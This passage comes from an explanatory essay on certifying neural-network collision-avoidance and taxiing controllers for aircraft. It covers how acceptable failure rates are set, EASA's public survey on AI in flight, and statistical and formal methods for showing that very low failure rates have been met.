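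A requirement that a controller be at least as safe as a human pilot can apply on average or in every situation. A controller that reacts faster than any pilot but sometimes turns back into the path of an overtaking aircraft, as the ACAS Xu networks did in Bak and Tran's search, might be safer on average. It would still kill some people whom an ordinary pilot would have saved. Requiring it to match a pilot in every situation would rule this out, but few controllers could pass, because pilots are very good at some things. A fixed failure rate is easier to state, but a strict one could keep out a controller that would have saved lives.

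### What EASA is asking the public

Regulators make most of these choices on the public's behalf, and EASA has begun asking people about AI more directly. Its survey, mainly for passengers, opened on 3 December 2026 and runs until 31 January 2027. According to ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Έρευνα της EASA για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πτήσεις* (2026), an article in a Greek defence and aviation magazine, people imagine a flight in which AI plays a role, then rate how comfortable they would feel, how much they would trust the technology and whether they would accept it. The survey also covers their ethical concerns.

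An earlier report on the plans, money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), lists five scenarios:

- automatic landing of drones;
- managing air traffic before flights take place;
- predicting when aircraft need maintenance;
- autonomous taxiing between runway and terminal;
- planning airport operations, such as gates and delays.

EASA wants to know whether people would let a system make decisions or only recommend them, and whether they think a human operator must always be able to intervene. It plans to use the results to update its guidance. Even with a favourable response, a system's approval would still depend on technical tests and certification. But according to money.ro, EASA would also consider ethics and trust before introducing a technically safe system.

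EASA also intends to compare the answers with those of aviation professionals, whom it surveyed in 2024 and 2025. Berlenga (2025) presents the results in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*. The professionals' average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Aerospace Testing International, and about two-thirds rejected at least one scenario. The professionals worried most about the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety. A strong majority wanted robust regulation, and participants feared that people would lose skills as AI took over their tasks.

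Answers like these can help a regulator decide which uses to allow and where to keep a person in charge. They can't supply p, because a score of 4.4 is compatible with many failure rates. Asking about failure rates directly might not help much either, since few people have a feel for the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. Questions about concrete trade-offs, such as the road and the rough terrain, would probably produce more useful answers. A survey aimed mainly at passengers may also under-represent people on the ground, who bear some of the risk without taking the flight.

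### Should the threshold come first?

Supporters of the guaranteed safe AI approach want explicit limits on risk before a system goes into use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states what is acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible.

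Katz and colleagues' result is a small example of such a guarantee. The model contains the random accelerations, the specification is that no NMAC occurs, and the proved limit is 6.05%. But nobody chose a threshold beforehand, so we can't judge from the calculation whether 6.05% is good enough.

One good reason to choose the threshold early is that developers who have already spent years on a controller will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate it achieves. An explicit number also gives regulators and the people at risk something to dispute, which is difficult when the trade-off is only implicit in a table of costs.

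ARIA, a British public research agency, funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, where Dalrymple has been a programme director. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the programme as still open for funding in September 2026, with teams working on formal verification, category theory and sociotechnical integration. Dalrymple has become doubtful about the timing, arguing in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* (January 2026) that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thinks the next best thing is to control and mitigate the harm. He was talking about systems far more capable than a collision avoidance network, for which some of the proofs already exist.

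The opposing view is that people can't set a sensible threshold in advance, because they discover many of the hazards and acceptable trade-offs only by operating the system. Aviation offers some support for this. The designers of Auto GCAS needed flight tests with pilots before they could say what counted as a nuisance activation. The ACAS X designers could adjust their cost function after seeing how many alerts and near mid-air collisions resulted. A precise requirement written before those experiments might have been wrong.

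But many discoveries of this kind don't concern the threshold. When Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet failed at runway intersections, they learned that a model needed to include intersections, which is no reason to change how often an aircraft may leave the runway. When Guy Katz and colleagues decided that violations of φ₂ were harmless, they changed their view of which outputs were bad, not the tolerable rate of collisions. It seems possible to fix the tolerable rate of serious harm early and leave the model, the list of hazards and the limit on false alerts open to revision.

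One way to do this is staged approval. EASA already takes roughly this approach in its rulemaking, where its guidance covered AI that assists people before AI that acts alone. For a single controller, each stage could have a limit on flight hours and an interim threshold. In the table below, the expected number of accidents in each stage is 0.01.

| Stage | Total flight hours | Highest accident rate per hour |
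|---|---|---|
| Test flights over empty land | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Limited service | 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Full service | 10 million | 10⁻⁹ |

The looser early limits let developers discover hazards while few aircraft are flying, but anyone on board during the tests faces 10,000 times the hourly risk allowed in full service. That may be acceptable for a test pilot who knows the danger, but not for passengers or people living below. Developers who miss an interim limit will also want to relax it, so the rules for changing a limit need to exist before the first stage begins.

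Uncertainty about traffic calls for a different remedy, which is to require safety for a whole set of encounter distributions instead of a single one. If 𝒟 is the set, the requirement becomes

P_D(NMAC) ≤ p for every D in 𝒟.

In the earlier example, the risk ratio stays below 0.18 as long as overtaking makes up less than about 29% of encounters. Engineers could therefore guarantee a ratio below 0.18 for every mix with up to 25% overtaking, without knowing the exact share. They could not guarantee it for every possible mix, because the ratio for overtaking encounters alone is 0.5.

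Katz and colleagues' limit of 6.05% holds for any mix of starting states, since it covers the worst one, but it assumes a single distribution of accelerations. Peper and colleagues' models allow a range for each probability and compute the worst case over all of them. Somebody still has to choose the set or the ranges, and a wider choice makes the requirement harder to meet. In the example above, though, operators can count overtaking encounters much sooner than NMACs. If the share of overtaking encounters climbed towards 25%, they would know that the guarantee was about to lapse and could restrict flights first.

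## Showing that a very low failure rate has been met

Once regulators have agreed on a failure rate, somebody has to show that the controller meets it. The most direct evidence is a long record of flying without a failure. Suppose the controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently from one hour to the next. The chance of flying n hours without a failure is then exp(−λn). If a rate makes this chance smaller than 5%, a clean record is good evidence against it. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore the λ for which

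exp(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Three billion hours is about 33 times what such a fleet would fly in a 30-year working life. One failure during those hours would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion.

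### The infeasibility results of 1993

Two papers from 1993 made this problem widely known. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing ten copies until one failed would take about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

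Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. For an observer with no prior opinion, t₀ hours without a failure make the chance of another t hours without one

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer must therefore see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

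Both papers also examined ways around the problem, including fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Each search takes longer because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain.

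Another approach is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that, without independence, the probability that the voting system fails over an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Three networks trained with the same simulator and reward would probably share even more weaknesses.

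*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes opposite conclusions that engineers have drawn from these results. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults because they think these invite self-delusion. Others defend certification rules that don't require a number, arguing that it is infeasible to show that a very low failure rate has been met. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both, because which engineering practices give better assurance is itself a question about probabilities.

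### Why retraining restarts the count

A failure-free flight record is evidence only about the controller that flew. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be. To regain confidence, engineers have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

They were writing about conventional programs, where a reviewer can at least see which lines have changed. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and in Kresse and colleagues' cruise control test it changed nearly all of the controller's behaviour. If developers retrain a controller after its fleet has flown for ten years, most of those flight hours may be evidence about commands that the new controller would no longer give. Proofs are much easier to renew, since the engineers can run the verifier again.

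### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before the test flights, engineers may have proved properties of the controller or built a simple, well-tested monitor around it, and ignoring this evidence seems wasteful. Bayesian statistics can use it, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

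Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p the rate they want to demonstrate. When there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the confidence c after n failure-free miles satisfies

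c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) · exp((p − ε)n).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the death rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε to a hundredth of that. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p. Their method requires 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%.

At very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. For an aircraft with p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a prior confidence of 90% reduces the three billion hours to about 750 million, so the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 250 years instead of 1,000. With a prior confidence of 95%, the fleet wouldn't need to fly at all, because the engineers would already have the confidence they wanted.

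The source of θ therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, verification of the safety monitor, and the record of similar systems, including how many of those that passed verification were later found to have faults. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The neural network verification competition provides some data of this kind by counting wrong answers, but its benchmarks are not a sample of aircraft projects.

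The method can also use flights from before a change as partial evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before its developers release a new version, and calculate how many more miles are needed to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
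| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles for the original version because the 90% prior confidence applied only to the original. A very long clean record for the original can even increase the mileage required of the new version. Such a record suggests that the original was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new version to be worse.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that stays the same while its surroundings change from winter to summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter runs replace only about 120 summer runs, even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work.

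The same arithmetic limits staged approval, described in the previous section. A thousand accident-free hours of test flights give a bound of 3 × 10⁻³, which is 30,000 times the 10⁻⁷ that the next stage requires. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more modest approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which the record so far only has to support a prediction for a limited period ahead. By the formula for an observer with no prior opinion, 1,000 accident-free hours give a 99% chance of 10 more. The operator can lengthen the period as the record grows. This limits the risk at each step but never shows that the rate is as low as 10⁻⁹.

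### A monitor that may be perfect

Run-time assurance can divide the burden between a learned controller and its monitor. Multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong, because a situation that is hard for the controller may also be hard for the monitor. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby avoided this problem by replacing the failure probability of the simple part of such a system with the probability that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

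Perfection is a property of the monitor as a whole, so it doesn't depend on which situation comes up. If we knew both numbers, we could therefore multiply them. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller needs it. Then

failures per hour ≤ dangerous commands per hour × P(monitor is imperfect).

If the learned controller gives a dangerous command at most once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fleet could demonstrate the controller's rate in five weeks. Engineers could retrain the controller and repeat only that test, provided the monitor stays the same. Here "monitor" has to include the backup and the switch from the learned controller to the backup, and hardware failures in these parts need a separate calculation.

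The one-in-10,000 figure is much harder to justify. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n past projects. The chance that it fails on the next project is 1/(n + 2) for somebody with no prior opinion. A company would therefore need about 10,000 earlier monitors, all perfect, to justify the figure from experience alone. Formal proof seems the only realistic source of such confidence, since it is meant to exclude faults altogether and a monitor is simple enough to be proved thoroughly.

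A single mistake can also make both numbers wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have misunderstood how intruders behave, and that this mistake would make the monitor useless and the controller dangerous once every 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a thousand times the limit.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

A simulator can produce encounters much faster than aircraft can fly them. If an aircraft has one encounter per 1,000 flight hours, three million simulated encounters without an NMAC would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 10⁻⁹ NMACs per flight hour. Bak and Tran ran far more simulations than that, and the early ACAS Xu networks had enough collisions that they would have failed such a test.

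Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs further. One method, importance sampling, makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. It draws encounters from a distribution q instead of the realistic one p, and multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x):

estimate = (1/N) Σ [encounter xᵢ ends in an NMAC] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose one intruder in 10,000 makes a sudden turn, and half of those encounters end in an NMAC. Ordinary simulation needs two million runs to produce about 100 NMACs. If the simulator makes half of all intruders turn, 400 runs are enough. Each NMAC then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated NMAC rate is 100 × 0.0002/400 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which equals the true rate.

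The method works well only if q makes all the important failures more common. Suppose the controller also sometimes steers into an intruder that is flying straight. The 400 runs would probably miss this failure, but if it did occur in one of them, it would count as about 2 instead of 0.0002 and raise the estimate a hundredfold.

Another method, splitting, divides the path to an NMAC into stages. The simulator copies the runs that come within 4,000 feet, continues the copies with new random disturbances, copies those that come within 2,000 feet, and so on. If there are six stages and one in ten runs passes at each stage, the probability of an NMAC is 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand runs can estimate it. Splitting relies on danger building up gradually, so it could easily miss a fault like the one Bak and Tran found, in which the advice suddenly reversed as the intruder passed behind the aircraft.

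Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on ACAS X, searches for likely failures without estimating their rate. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise and the intruder's manoeuvres. It receives a reward for causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it tends to find the most likely failures. This is very useful for engineers fixing them, but a search that finds no failures doesn't establish an upper bound on the failure rate.

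### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a guarantee about the next run, without assuming any particular distribution. It works as follows.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a run went, such as the error in the predicted position of the intruder.
2. Record the score in n calibration runs and sort the results.
3. Choose the acceptable chance of error, δ, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
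4. The next run's score will be no higher than this with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The method works because, if a new run is like the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. With 99 runs and δ = 1%, the limit is the highest score so far. With fewer runs, the method can't give a 99% guarantee, because δ can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) for n runs. Guaranteeing a δ of one in a billion would take about a billion calibration runs, so the method doesn't avoid the testing burden.

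Conformal prediction suits predictions that need only moderate confidence, like the 70% error range in Beirami and Islam's throttle monitor. It also requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Retraining the controller or moving to busier airspace can break this condition, and so can a monitor that changes the aircraft's path in response to the prediction.

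### The share of inputs that breaks a property

Probabilistic verification of a network replaces random samples with proofs about regions of the input space. The user supplies a probability distribution for the inputs, and the verifier computes guaranteed limits on the probability that the output satisfies a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method.

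1. Take the undecided box of inputs with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on sample points in the box, and use them to guess where safe outputs give way to unsafe ones.
3. Cut the box into pieces along that boundary as far as possible.
4. Use CROWN, a bounding method, to prove pieces entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Keep the rest as undecided and repeat.

The probability of a safe output is at least the total probability of the safe boxes, and at most 1 minus the total for the unsafe ones. The samples only guide the cutting, so a bad guess slows the analysis but doesn't invalidate the limits.

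Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. The runs took between 47 and 386 seconds on a graphics processor. The probability of a safe output was between 98.5% and 100% for one network and between 92.3% and 97.2% for another, so the second network gives an unsafe output for at least 2.8% of inputs under this distribution. ProbStar, an earlier tool, gave wider intervals for all nine networks, and a basic branch-and-bound method did not finish any of them within two hours.

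The property's definition is a little unclear. Li and colleagues call it P2 and say it forbids "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, but φ₂, as defined by Guy Katz and colleagues, only forbids that advisory from having the worst score. The results are therefore better evidence of the method's precision than of the networks' safety. The table compares that precision with one in a billion.

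| | Probability | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest interval | 0.015 | 15 million |
| Widest interval | 0.076 | 76 million |
| Smallest regions examined | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |

Faster computers are unlikely to close this gap. The undecided boxes form a layer along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which has four dimensions when there are five inputs. Halving the layer's thickness therefore takes roughly 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes. Getting from 0.015 to 10⁻⁹ takes about 24 halvings, or about 16²⁴ ≈ 10²⁹ times as many boxes. More inputs make the problem harder. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the intervals were between 0.08 and 0.65 wide, even though Li and colleagues stopped at regions of 10⁻³.

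A proof that a property holds for every input in a region shows that the probability of a violation there is exactly zero. Reluplex produced such a proof for φ₃. This kind of proof can show that a limit of 10⁻⁹ is met, which no feasible amount of sampling could do, but only for a property of the network's outputs, not for collisions.

### Sampling error and model error

All these estimates can be wrong by chance. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves this sampling error. An estimate based on 100 simulated NMACs is typically off by about 10%, which hardly matters when the limits are stated as orders of magnitude.

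Model error comes from differences between the simulation and real flight, and extra runs don't reduce it. Suppose simulations give a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is badly wrong and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The average rate is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

eleven times the limit. A trillion more simulated encounters would not change the second term, which comes entirely from doubt about the model.

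Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that computers had become fast enough for very long simulated tests, so the remaining doubt was increasingly about the test equipment and the program that checks each result. In slides from 2025 titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are as improbable as regulators require "are so often wrong", though he doesn't attribute this to dishonesty.

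Real flights can reveal some errors in a simulator's model long before they could confirm a failure rate. If the simulator predicts that aircraft will come within 2,000 feet of each other in one encounter in ten, and this happens in 40 of the first 200 real encounters instead of about 20, the model is almost certainly wrong. A match between prediction and flight data is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can be accurate about ordinary encounters and still leave out the rare ones that end in a collision.
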